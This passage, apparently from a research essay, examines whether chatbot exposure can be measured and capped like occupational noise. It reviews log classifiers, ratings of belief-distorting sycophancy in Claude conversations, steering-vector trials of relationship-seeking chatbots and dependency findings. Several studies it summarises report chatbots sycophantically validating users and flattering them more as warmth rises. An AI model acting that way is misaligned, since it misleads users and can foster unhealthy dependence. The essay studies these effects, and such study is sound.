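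Both analyses are observational, so they can't prove harm or rule it out. They do show how easily concern about screens can go beyond the evidence, and a legislature that set a two-hour limit for chatbots today might have to withdraw it, as the paediatricians did with theirs.

In January 2026, the American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) replaced its earlier guidance with a policy that again sets no general hour limit for older children. The academy also asked companies to change their products, including by turning off autoplay for minors by default and reducing features that prolong use. In *Connecting policy to practice*, Radesky, who chaired the responsible council while it prepared the policy, explains that endless scrolling can disturb sleep and, through it, mood and attention. Tiffany Munzer, the policy's lead author, said in an ABC News report carried by the Texas station KVIA that rigid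 rules can backfire for parents. The precedent therefore weakens the case for hour limits but supports restrictions on design, which ITIF mostly rejects.

Chatbots also differ from the screens in that research. Libby Milkovich, one of the policy's co-authors, told Coffey (2026), in *New AAP 'Screen Time' Recommendations Focus Less on Screens*, that the old limits came from studies of television. Unlike a chatbot, a television does not answer its viewers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that people normally feel heard only by other people, and that earlier reviews found no conclusive evidence that other technologies reliably reduce loneliness. If chatbots can help people in ways that television could not, they may also be able to harm them in new ways, and reassuring results about television are weak evidence about either effect.

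A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users makes 5% of them, or five million people, lonelier by one standard deviation, which is a large change, and doesn't affect the rest. The average effect would be only d = 0.05, and a trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. At that rate, about four people in Guingrich and Graziano's Replika group would have been harmed.

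Occupational limits already allow for harm that affects only a minority, since NIOSH judged its noise limit by the share of workers who would be impaired, not by average hearing loss. Opponents of a general chatbot limit can answer that it would also restrict the 95% of users who come to no harm, and that protection should go to the people who need it. Targeted protection would be the better policy if anyone could identify those people in advance.

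## Whether exposure to a chatbot can be measured

To find the minority of users who come to harm, or to set a limit for everyone, researchers have to know how much contact each person has had with a chatbot. A noise dosimeter gives a factory worker's noise exposure over a day as one number. Chatbot exposure could be measured in at least seven ways, which don't always rank people in the same order.

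| Measure of dose | What it captures | What it misses | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Time taken from other activities | What the chatbot did in that time | The company, and partly the user's phone |
| Messages | Number of exchanges | Their length and content | The company, and users who export their history |
| Words received | How much the chatbot said | Whether anyone read it | The company, and users who export their history |
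| Days used | How regular the habit is | The difference between five minutes and five hours | The company, and roughly the user's memory |
| Months since first use | How long the contact has lasted | Breaks, and how heavy the use was | The company, and the user's memory |
| Share of emotional conversation | What the person uses the chatbot for | The total amount of use | Anyone with access to the conversations |
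| Strength of sycophancy or relationship-seeking | How the chatbot behaves | How long the person was exposed to it | Anyone can test a model, but only logs show what one user received |

Smith and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any one of these is enough. Relationship scientists call a relationship close when the partners' influence on each other is strong, diverse, frequent and long-lasting. Days and months of use cover frequency and duration, but someone could ask a chatbot for a recipe every day for a year without being influenced much by it.

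### Minutes, messages and months

California's law measures exposure in minutes, which are easy to count for spoken conversation. They are harder to count for text, because a server records when messages arrive but not whether anyone is still reading. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which collected chat histories donated by users, reports an average conversation length of 16.6 hours, with a standard deviation of 198.7 hours, even though the average conversation had only six turns. Presumably, people had left a chat and come back to it days or weeks later.

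How researchers handle idle time affects what their data can show about a limit. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot called Ash, counted any session longer than 120 minutes as 120 minutes. This limits how much an app left open overnight can inflate the totals, but it also records a real four-hour conversation as two hours, so the data can't show what happens after the second hour of a session.

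*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used a different rule in a four-week trial with 981 people. If one message followed another within a minute, the researchers counted the time between them. Otherwise they counted 15 seconds. Five minutes spent writing a message about a bereavement would therefore count as 15 seconds, while the time between messages sent 50 seconds apart would count in full. The researchers checked the rule against the true length of voice conversations and found that its estimates broadly tracked that length but tended to be too low.

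Counting messages avoids the problem of idle time, but messages vary in length. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a 30-day pilot trial of software that teaches mindfulness, people using one chatbot sent an average of 118 messages each and people using another sent 46. The first group had about two and a half times the exposure by message count, but typed only 20% more characters and were active on only 23% more days. Counting words received could produce a different result, since a chatbot can reply to one line with a page.

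Message counts are also a poor way to compare voice with text, because people tend to put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time aloud. Phang and colleagues preferred duration for this reason. Microsoft, however, judged XiaoIce by the number of turns per session, which rose from 5 in its first version to 23 in its sixth, according to Smith and colleagues.

Months since first use is the weakest of the simple measures. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 439 Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more heavily than average in the first survey used them 0.43 standard deviations more heavily than average in the second. A difference of one standard deviation in months of prior use predicted a difference of only 0.01 standard deviations in later use. By the second survey, 108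 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI, but their months since first use had continued to increase.

### Emotional use in OpenAI's logs

Phang and colleagues also examined what people used ChatGPT for. They wrote 25 classifiers, which instruct a language model to answer a question about a conversation with yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers check for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If a relevant broad classifier returns yes, narrower ones follow. Twelve of these concern the user's messages (such as whether the user is seeking comfort), six concern the chatbot's (such as whether it uses a pet name), and two concern an exchange between them.

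OpenAI ran about 36 million of these classifications on more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading the conversations. The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk with ChatGPT aloud. It compared a random sample of voice users with heavy users, defined as anyone who was among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often, and some classifiers more than twice as often.

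Even among the heavy users, a small group accounted for much of the emotional use. The researchers analysed about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English. For most of them, most of the classifiers for emotional use flagged less than 1% of conversations or none. A classifier flagged conversations regularly only among the top tenth of users, and for a few people it flagged more than half. Hours of use would therefore be a poor guide to emotional exposure, since most heavy users had little of it.

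This also makes overall averages hard to interpret. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude are emotional. That figure could reflect many people who confide in Claude now and then, or a few who do so every night, and an exposure limit would affect the two groups very differently.

The researchers also asked users eleven questions and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users answered much like the others, but were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. Only a minority in either group called it a friend. For about 400 people, the researchers could compare answers with logs, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is useful evidence that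 the classifiers detect something real. The sample was skewed, though, because people chose whether to answer and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode had started on phones.

In an early check of about 399,000 conversations, most emotion classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. But when Phang and colleagues assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversation, and the text chatbot showed more emotional behaviour than either voice version. People who want emotional conversation seem to choose voice, so a regulator who used the conversation logs to count voice minutes more heavily would be measuring who uses voice rather than its effect on them.

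### Rating the chatbot's behaviour

Unlike emotional conversation, which measures what the user wants, intensity measures what the chatbot does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is one large-scale attempt to rate something like intensity in real use. The researchers, who worked mainly at Anthropic, had a language model rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One scale, from none to severe, rated the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, most often because Claude validated them sycophantically. Others rated the risk that users would hand over moral judgements or important decisions, how attached they were to Claude, and how much they relied on it.

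Severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, although Sharma and colleagues found that distortion mostly grew as a conversation went on. Most important for measuring a dose, they could not add up what any one person had received over a week, because privacy limited them to looking at single conversations.

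The result also depends on the threshold the researcher sets. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested a detector for conversations in which the user forms a one-sided attachment. A language model judged each conversation five times at every turn. When the detector required all five votes to flag a conversation, it made no mistakes on 30 invented conversations. When it required three, it wrongly flagged six of the ten merely sycophantic conversations, and when it required one, it flagged nine. Claude both wrote and judged the test conversations, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the detector would perform with real people.

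Longer conversations are more likely to be wrongly counted as emotional. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and a single flag is enough to count the whole conversation as emotional. A harmless conversation of 10 messages then has about a 10% chance of being counted as emotional, and one of 100 messages has a 63% chance. If a regulator multiplied a conversation's minutes by its emotional score, length would count twice, once in the minutes and again in the higher chance of a false flag.

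Phang and colleagues tested a correction for this in their trial data. If a conversation has N messages, of which m are flagged, they calculate the chance that a random sample of K messages would include at least one flagged message:

Adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With a sample of 10, one flagged message in 100 scores 0.1 instead of 1. The correction lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to other users', but the overall pattern remained.

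### Minutes multiplied by intensity

The noise dose suggests a way to combine time and behaviour. Under NIOSH's limit, a minute at 94 dBA counts as much as eight minutes at 85. A chatbot dose could likewise give each kind of conversation a weight (w) and multiply it by the minutes spent on it (t):

Weighted minutes = w₁ × t₁ + w₂ × t₂ + … + wₙ × tₙ

Two people each chat with a chatbot for 90 minutes in an evening. A programmer spends 85 minutes fixing code and 5 complaining about her boss. A recently widowed man spends 80 minutes talking about his wife and 10 planning a train journey. Suppose a minute of emotional support has a weight of 1 and a minute of practical help 0.1.

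Programmer: 85 × 0.1 + 5 × 1 = 13.5 weighted minutes

Widower: 10 × 0.1 + 80 × 1 = 81 weighted minutes

A plain timer would treat the two users the same, but by this measure the man has had six times the programmer's dose. A limit of 60 weighted minutes would stop him and not her. If practical help had a weight of 0.8 instead, she would be at 73 weighted minutes and he at 88, and the limit would stop both. Their conversations are the same under either weight, so whether the programmer may finish her work depends only on the choice of weight.

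In Sharma and colleagues' ratings, moderate or severe risk was at least eight times as common in conversations about relationships as in those about software. That ratio can't be used as a weight, because it compares how often a problem appeared, not how much harm a minute of each conversation does. Weighting by topic would also treat the widower as more exposed because he talks about his grief. If sycophancy is the hazard, a coding assistant that praises a hopeless business plan should have a higher weight than a chatbot that suggests he ring his sister.

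Weights based on behaviour need an exchange rate between time and intensity. NIOSH could check its exchange rate for noise against hearing tests, but nobody has measured one for chatbots. In the general formula C × tⁿ = k, multiplying minutes by intensity assumes that n is 1. Compare 30 minutes with a chatbot of intensity 4 and 120 minutes with a chatbot of intensity 1:

| Value of n | 30 minutes at intensity 4 | 120 minutes at intensity 1 | Larger dose |
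|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.9 | 11.0 | The short, strong conversation |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | Neither |
| 2 | 3,600 | 14,400 | The long, mild conversation |

Without knowing n, a regulator can't tell which of these two people has had more exposure. The example also assumes that intensity 4 is four times as strong as intensity 1. Kirk and colleagues could set the strength of relationship-seeking inside their own model, but an outsider rating a commercial chatbot has only labels such as "mild" and "severe", which are not quantities.

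A curve in which harm rises with intensity and then falls would cause worse problems. Suppose that moderate flattery does the most harm because users find extreme flattery ridiculous. A weight that keeps rising with intensity would then assign the highest dose to people who had stopped taking the chatbot seriously. Researchers could correct this if they knew the curve, because weights don't have to keep rising. The A-weighting used for noise already gives middle pitches more weight than very high or very low ones.

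A curve that changes direction over time is harder to deal with. If the first half hour comforts the widower and the second undoes the comfort, each minute's effect depends on the minutes before it, so a minute has no fixed weight. Researchers would look for the exchange rate between time and intensity by finding combinations that have the same effect. But he might feel equally well after 10 minutes and after 50, so a short conversation with a stronger chatbot could have the same effect as either, which would give two exchange rates.

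### Self-reports, donated logs and other apps

Researchers without access to logs usually ask people how much they use chatbots. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* reports on a study that tracked web browsing and found that people's estimates of their AI use correlated only moderately with their actual use. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted they would use AI for 33% of a set of simple tasks, but the actual rate was 47%.

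People seem even worse at describing how they use chatbots. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analysed 140,834 messages from 52 people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Before seeing the results, participants ranked their uses of AI, such as asking it to make a decision or to help them think one through. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use. Participants tended to underestimate how often they asked for verdicts and overestimate how often they asked for help reaching their own. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between how participants understood the categories and how the classifier applied them, although 92% agreed afterwards that the analysis was accurate.

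The thesis *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* is more favourable to surveys. It concludes that self-reports are a workable measure of how much people use ChatGPT, and that logs add detail. But it compares groups without linking any person's answers to their own log. A dose-response curve requires the right dose for each person, and a group comparison can hide individual errors because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

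Donated logs are the best alternative for researchers outside the companies. ChatGPT users can download their history, which includes the time of every message, and give it to researchers. Cheng, Lam and colleagues built a tool that labels a history automatically and gives the user a file of labels and totals to share, so the researchers never receive the conversations. The tool still sends the text to Google's Gemini for labelling, which some people would refuse to allow. The same method could produce weighted minutes once somebody had decided on the weights.

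However, few people take part. Of 932 people who began Cheng, Lam and colleagues' survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) obtained Character.AI logs from 237 users and found that these donors had used chatbots for longer and confided in them more than other participants. The paper contradicts itself on whether donors were also heavier users. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that people who agreed to a second donation used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't, which is somewhat reassuring. But everyone in that comparison had already donated a ChatGPT history, so it can't show how donors differ from people who never share one.

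Logs from companion apps are especially scarce. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users, had 145 usable transcripts from Replika and Character.AI and describes such data as otherwise inaccessible.

A complete log from one product may still miss much of a person's exposure. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.AI. These figures total 116%, so many people must use more than one. Someone who works with ChatGPT and confides in Character.AI would have a record like the programmer's at one company and like the widower's at the other.

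Measurements of exposure also go out of date. Among the 52 donors, the number of messages each person sent roughly doubled every year, so a researcher who measured use once and harm two years later could underestimate use at the later date by a factor of four.

### Scales for dependence

A dose-response curve also needs a measurable outcome, and emotional dependence is one of the hardest to measure. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 36 articles on dependence. Nineteen were correlational studies that measured everything at a single point in time, and only one was an experiment.

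Many of the questionnaires in these articles are adapted from scales for addiction to social media, smartphones or the internet. Others are new but cover the same symptoms, such as craving, withdrawal and loss of other interests. Diel and colleagues warn that such scales may not distinguish emotional from practical reliance. During an outage, the programmer might feel anxious because she has a deadline and score as highly as the widower, who misses the chatbot's company. Scales that concentrate on attachment have the opposite fault, since people can be fond of a chatbot without depending on it.

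One study in the review classed 76% of 1,000 chatbot users as lightly to moderately dependent. If a regulator used that scale to define harm, most users would already count as harmed to some degree, which suggests that the scale also picks up ordinary habits.

Phang and colleagues used two scales in their trial. The emotional dependence scale comes from research on dependent relationships between people and covers symptoms such as intense longing for a partner. The other scale covers addiction-like use of ChatGPT, including preoccupation and loss of control. Separating the two is an improvement, but it is uncertain whether questions about a partner mean the same thing when the partner is software. The researchers first used both scales at the end of week one, so any dependence that formed during that week became part of the baseline and the trial could not detect it as a change.

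Sharma and colleagues rated attachment and reliance separately, which suggests another improvement. Researchers could use a questionnaire to ask what the person misses when the chatbot is unavailable, and score help with work separately from comfort.

### How measurement errors change a limit

Random errors in measuring the dose make a dose-response curve look flatter than it is. Suppose that loneliness truly rises by 2 points for every extra hour of daily use, but people misremember their hours so badly that half of the variation in their answers is error. A straight line fitted to those answers would rise by only about 1 point per hour. A panel that tolerated a 2-point rise would set the limit at two hours instead of one. Errors of this size are plausible, because they would still leave a correlation of about 0.7 between reported and true hours.

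The same errors can hide a threshold. Suppose harm begins abruptly at two hours of use. Some people who used the chatbot for three hours will report 90 minutes, and some who used it for 90 minutes will report three hours. Risk will then appear to rise gradually with reported use, and a panel might conclude that no amount of use is safe.

Consistent errors in self-reported use can make a limit too strict. If everyone reports half their true hours, harm that occurs at two hours appears in the data at one. A company's timer would measure actual use, so a limit based on that data would stop users at half the dose that caused the harm.

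Random errors in the endpoint distort the slope less, but they make it less certain, which lowers the limit calculated by the benchmark-dose method. Overlap between the exposure and endpoint measures is a more serious problem. If a dependence scale gives points for using a chatbot often, or for struggling to work without it, heavy users will score higher even if nobody has been emotionally harmed. The curve would rise steadily with hours of use, and a larger sample would only make the false result look more precise.

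## Whether harm increases with the amount of use

Even a perfect measure of dose would help to set a limit only if larger doses did more harm. Two large trials come closest to testing this, but neither shows the effect of an extra hour of use. In the first, people who used a chatbot more ended the month worse off, but they had chosen how much to use it. In the second, researchers controlled how warmly the chatbot behaved but gave everyone roughly the same amount of time with it.

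### Heavy users in a four-week trial

The first is a trial of 981 people by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how using the chatbot affected participants' social lives. The researchers randomly assigned each person a text version of ChatGPT, one with a neutral voice or one with a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. They asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or roughly 300 each.

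People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. This held across all three versions of the chatbot and all three kinds of topic.

The paper's two versions differ on the effects of what the researchers did randomise. In the first, from March 2025, voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal topics slightly increased loneliness and tended to lower dependence. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found no significant effects of voice or topic. The revision is easier to believe, because with nine groups and four outcomes a few differences will look significant by chance.

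That null result doesn't rule out small effects. Each version of the chatbot had about 327 users, and a simple comparison between two groups of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about d = 0.22 or larger. The drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found with sycophantic chatbots was slightly smaller than that.

The link with daily use has a different problem, which a larger sample would not fix, because participants could choose to use the chatbot for longer than assigned. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, barely above what the researchers had asked for, but individual averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes. Whatever made some people want to go well beyond the assigned time may also explain why they ended the month lonelier.

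The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it lacks the background level that the benchmark-dose method starts from. Fang and colleagues can compare someone who used ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day with someone who used it for two. But they can't tell whether the two-minute user was better or worse off than someone who never used it, so they could miss a benefit at low doses.

### When loneliness comes first

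When people choose how much to use a chatbot, heavy users can end up lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect. Suppose 100 people spend a month using a chatbot that has no effect on anyone. Twenty of them have a bad month, perhaps because a relationship ends. They talk to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day and finish with a loneliness score of 50. The other 80 have an ordinary month, use it for 3 minutes a day and finish with a score of 40. These figures are invented, but the average use of 5.4 minutes a day is close to the real trial's figure.

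A straight line through these data rises by 10 points over 12 minutes, or 0.83 points a minute. A panel that tolerated a rise of 2 points would let people use the chatbot for only about 2.4 minutes more than the light users did. This limit wouldn't prevent any loneliness, because the chatbot didn't cause any. If the conversations had given those twenty people some comfort, the limit would leave them slightly worse off that month.

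Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start only partly helps. In this example, both groups might have started at 40, with the break-ups coming in the second week.

This problem is even worse in surveys that compare people at one moment. Free Malaysia Today's *Could daily AI chatbot use be linked to higher depression symptoms?* (2026) covers a study in *JAMA Network Open* in which daily chatbot users had more depressive symptoms than less frequent users. Many people, especially younger ones, turn to chatbots when they feel low, so some difference would appear even if chatbots were harmless. Across the literature they reviewed, Diel and colleagues also found only a correlation, and it was between mental health symptoms and problematic use, not hours of use.

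Repeated surveys can at least show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. This appears to be the 12-month study that Vannoy and colleagues cite in their review. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. At any one time, 26% to 30% were using chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

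Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, isolation predicted more social chatbot use four months later, and more use predicted more isolation four months after that. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but heavier use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

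Dunn thinks the broader measure captures something stable, closer to a person's self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. That is plausible, but the result from the single question may also be a fluke, since the analysis was exploratory and Folk and Dunn themselves urge caution. The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots appeared with both measures. If so, a simple comparison of heavy and light users will tend to exaggerate any harm from use.

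Folk and Dunn also asked about break-ups, house moves and other major events, which might have increased both loneliness and chatbot use. These events did not predict more chatbot use afterwards, so the invented example is somewhat less likely to explain their results. Smaller troubles that they didn't ask about could still have increased both.

*Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, an Association for Psychological Science article on this research, reports that even small increases in use made a difference to loneliness. That would make a generous safe threshold less likely. But the surveys asked people how often they had used chatbots over the previous four months, so the finding can't be converted into minutes of use. In the year-long Character.AI study, however, Zhang and colleagues found no direct link between how intensely continuing users talked to chatbots and their later well-being.

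### Varying the chatbot instead of the minutes

Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem of voluntary doses by choosing the dose themselves, using a tool called a steering vector.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and reworks them layer by layer before it picks each word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's own at one of those layers:

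steered state = original state + λ × v

Here v is the vector and λ (lambda) is its strength. To find v, Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of paired replies, one inviting a personal bond and one avoiding it. They adjusted v until adding it made the first kind more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The trial used five settings of an open model, Llama 3.1. At λ = −1 the chatbot avoided any hint of a relationship, at 0 it was unmodified, and at +1 it strongly encouraged a personal bond.

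The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be warm or cold, because users can talk a chatbot out of an instruction. When simulated users asked instructed models to change their manner halfway through a conversation, the models' relationship-seeking scores moved by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model's scores moved by less than a quarter of a point. This difference matters a great deal in a dose-response study, because participants who can change the dose are once again choosing it themselves.

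The scale didn't vary warmth alone, though. On a standard test, the steered model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, settings slightly beyond those in the trial. People who got the warmer chatbot probably also got more flattery.

In the month-long trial of 2,028 people, about 400 used each setting. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and half debated government policy. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

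The chatbot's appeal and people's attachment to it both peaked near λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Over the four weeks, people came to like the relationship-seeking versions less, yet each week they were sadder that their conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. They came to like the relationship-avoiding versions more.

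Commercial models are close to that peak. The study's scoring put the median 2025 model near λ = 0.28. Raising λ by 1 adds about 2.39 points on the ten-point scale, so new models' yearly rise of almost a point equals about 0.4 λ units. If that trend had continued, the typical model would have reached 0.5 in roughly seven months. This is a rough estimate, and a company can reverse the trend with one round of retraining.

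### A curve that rises and then falls

The benchmark-dose method needs a curve that never changes direction, and this one does. An invented formula with a peak in the same place shows what goes wrong. Suppose attachment, on a 100-point scale, follows

attachment = 40 + 8λ − 8λ²

| Setting (λ) | Attachment |
|---|---|
| −1 | 24 |
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 42 |
| 1 | 40 |

If a panel sets 41 as the highest value it will accept, settings below about 0.15 pass, those from there to about 0.85 fail, and those above 0.85 pass again. A company whose chatbot sits at 0.5 could therefore comply by making it *more* relationship-seeking. A toxicologist who tested only 0 and 1 would find no difference between them and record 1 as the highest dose with no observed effect, which would put the point of departure beyond the worst part of the curve.

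The panel could cap λ at 0.15 and ignore the second safe region. This would treat the most intense chatbots as harmful even though they create no more attachment than the unmodified one. The cap is probably still right, because attachment isn't the only endpoint. Sycophancy kept rising with λ where attachment did not, so a chatbot at λ = 1 might be safer in terms of attachment but more sycophantic.

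Some of the measured curves change direction more than once. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or spend some unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Overall, 44% said goodbye. The rate was highest for moderately relationship-seeking versions, but it was also raised at the coldest setting. On average, the warm versions did not differ significantly from the cold ones, so a study with just one warm chatbot and one cold one could easily have missed the pattern.

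These results all concern how affectionate the chatbot was. Nobody has plotted the same curve for minutes of use, and its shape could be different. People tired of an overly affectionate chatbot, but they may or may not tire of a chatbot after an hour.

### One more person in every 23

Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking for the chatbot and their separation distress rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without missing it more. The remaining 23% missed it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming, by analogy with addictions in which people keep wanting something they no longer enjoy.

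They then calculated the number needed to harm, a figure from epidemiology. It gives how many people must meet a hazard for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without)

One additional person showed the dependency pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. That is an increase of 4.3 percentage points, and the published odds ratio implies that the share rose from about 21% to about 25%. When people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics were compared with those who had neither, there was one additional case for every 11 people, which corresponds to a rise from about 18% to about 27%.

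NIOSH's excess risk of 8% after 40 years at 85 dBA is equivalent to a number needed to harm of 12.5, which is in the same range. But the harms are hardly comparable. NIOSH counted people who could no longer hear speech properly, whereas Kirk and colleagues used only the direction of each trend, so a participant whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as one who became distraught.

The statistical evidence for the figure of 23 is also weak. Its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual cutoff. The evidence for the combination with emotional topics is much stronger (p = 0.002). In both cases, "without exposure" means a month with a cold chatbot, so a regulator can't use these figures to estimate how many people would become dependent compared with never using a chatbot.

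### Emotional and social health after the month

The dependency pattern did not come with worse health. Relationship-seeking changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make the null result far more informative than the one from Guingrich and Graziano's trial of 183 people. For emotional health, the lower bound matches the average change if one user in twenty got worse by a full standard deviation and everyone else stayed the same. The interval excludes a much larger average harm from warmth at this amount of use.

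The topic made a small difference. People who spent the month on emotional subjects finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who argued about policy (interval −0.11 to −0.01). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person from the emotional group would have lower emotional health about 52% of the time.

This could mean that emotional conversations with a chatbot are slightly harmful, or that political ones are slightly beneficial. Kirk and colleagues tried to find out which by comparing both groups with people who had only one session. The emotional group was no different from them, and the political group was better off. They suggest that people in the emotional group missed a benefit more than they were harmed. That interpretation needs caution because the comparison was not random, and it is odd that a month of policy debates with a chatbot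 would improve people's mood.

### One conversation compared with twenty

Kirk and colleagues came closest to varying the amount of use when they compared their month-long study with their single-session study. People who had talked to the chatbot for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye to it as people who had talked to it once. Relationship-seeking behavior by the chatbot also made people in the month-long study more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100, but had no such effect in the single-session study.

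People from the same pool signed up for separate studies, one with a single session and one with twenty, rather than being randomly assigned. That makes this weaker evidence that more exposure creates more attachment. Someone willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may already be friendlier towards chatbots, or more conscientious, and conscientious people might well say goodbye even without feeling attached.

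The result on future companionship is harder to interpret because the two groups answered at different times. The month-long group answered just after their last conversation, while the single-session group answered weeks after theirs, so a single session might have had an effect that had worn off by then. The goodbye result doesn't have this problem, because both groups made that choice at the end of a session.

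In principle, Kirk and colleagues could easily have randomised the number of sessions, because they already had the chatbot, the participants and the questionnaires. They could have assigned people to one, five, ten or twenty conversations. But total use would still have been measured in minutes, whereas the laws concern hours.

### What the pooled studies add

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have so far mostly shown that findings on whether use makes people lonelier vary with the type of study. *The Relation between AI-Human Interaction and Human-Human Social Connectedness* (Wei, Xie and Cheung, 2026) reviewed 29 studies and pooled eight. Talking to a chatbot was associated with better social connectedness in experiments, but general chatbot use had no clear link with it in surveys taken at a single point in time.

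Selection could explain the gap between surveys and experiments if lonely people use chatbots more, because that would make use look worse in surveys than it is. Dose could also explain it, since experiments usually involve short conversations while some survey respondents talk to chatbots for hours. The same gap would appear if chatbots help at first but do harm with longer use. The pooled results can't separate these explanations. A related preprint, *General-Purpose LLM Chatbots as Informal Step-0 Support* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2025), adds that none of its included studies checked whether chatbot users went on to seek help from people, which we would need to know to judge whether chatbots displace human help.

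The evidence for older adults is even more limited. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with a total of 190 people and estimated that loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations. The interval ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, which includes both a very large benefit and a severe harm, so the average is nearly useless.

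Individual trials with a proper comparison group point to small benefits or none. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students became less lonely over a semester with or without a well-being app called Flourish, but loneliness fell slightly faster among those with the app (β = −0.03), who used it on about three and a half days a week. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

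None of these trials was designed to find the point at which use becomes harmful. Li and colleagues treat dependence and displacement as documented in some groups of users, but they report no estimate yet of how much of either chatbots cause across the population.

### Minutes in the trials and hours in the law

Kirk and colleagues' participants had 20 sessions of 5 to 10 minutes, which makes 100 to 200 minutes in a month. Under California's default limit of two hours a day, a teenager could use that up in less than two days. Other trials covered a similar range:

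| Trial | Schedule | Total per person | Days at two hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes a day for 7 days | 105 minutes | 0.9 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 20 sessions of 5 to 10 minutes | 100 to 200 minutes | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Fang and colleagues, average user | 5.32 minutes a day for 28 days | 149 minutes | 1.2 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days | At least 210 minutes | At least 1.8 |
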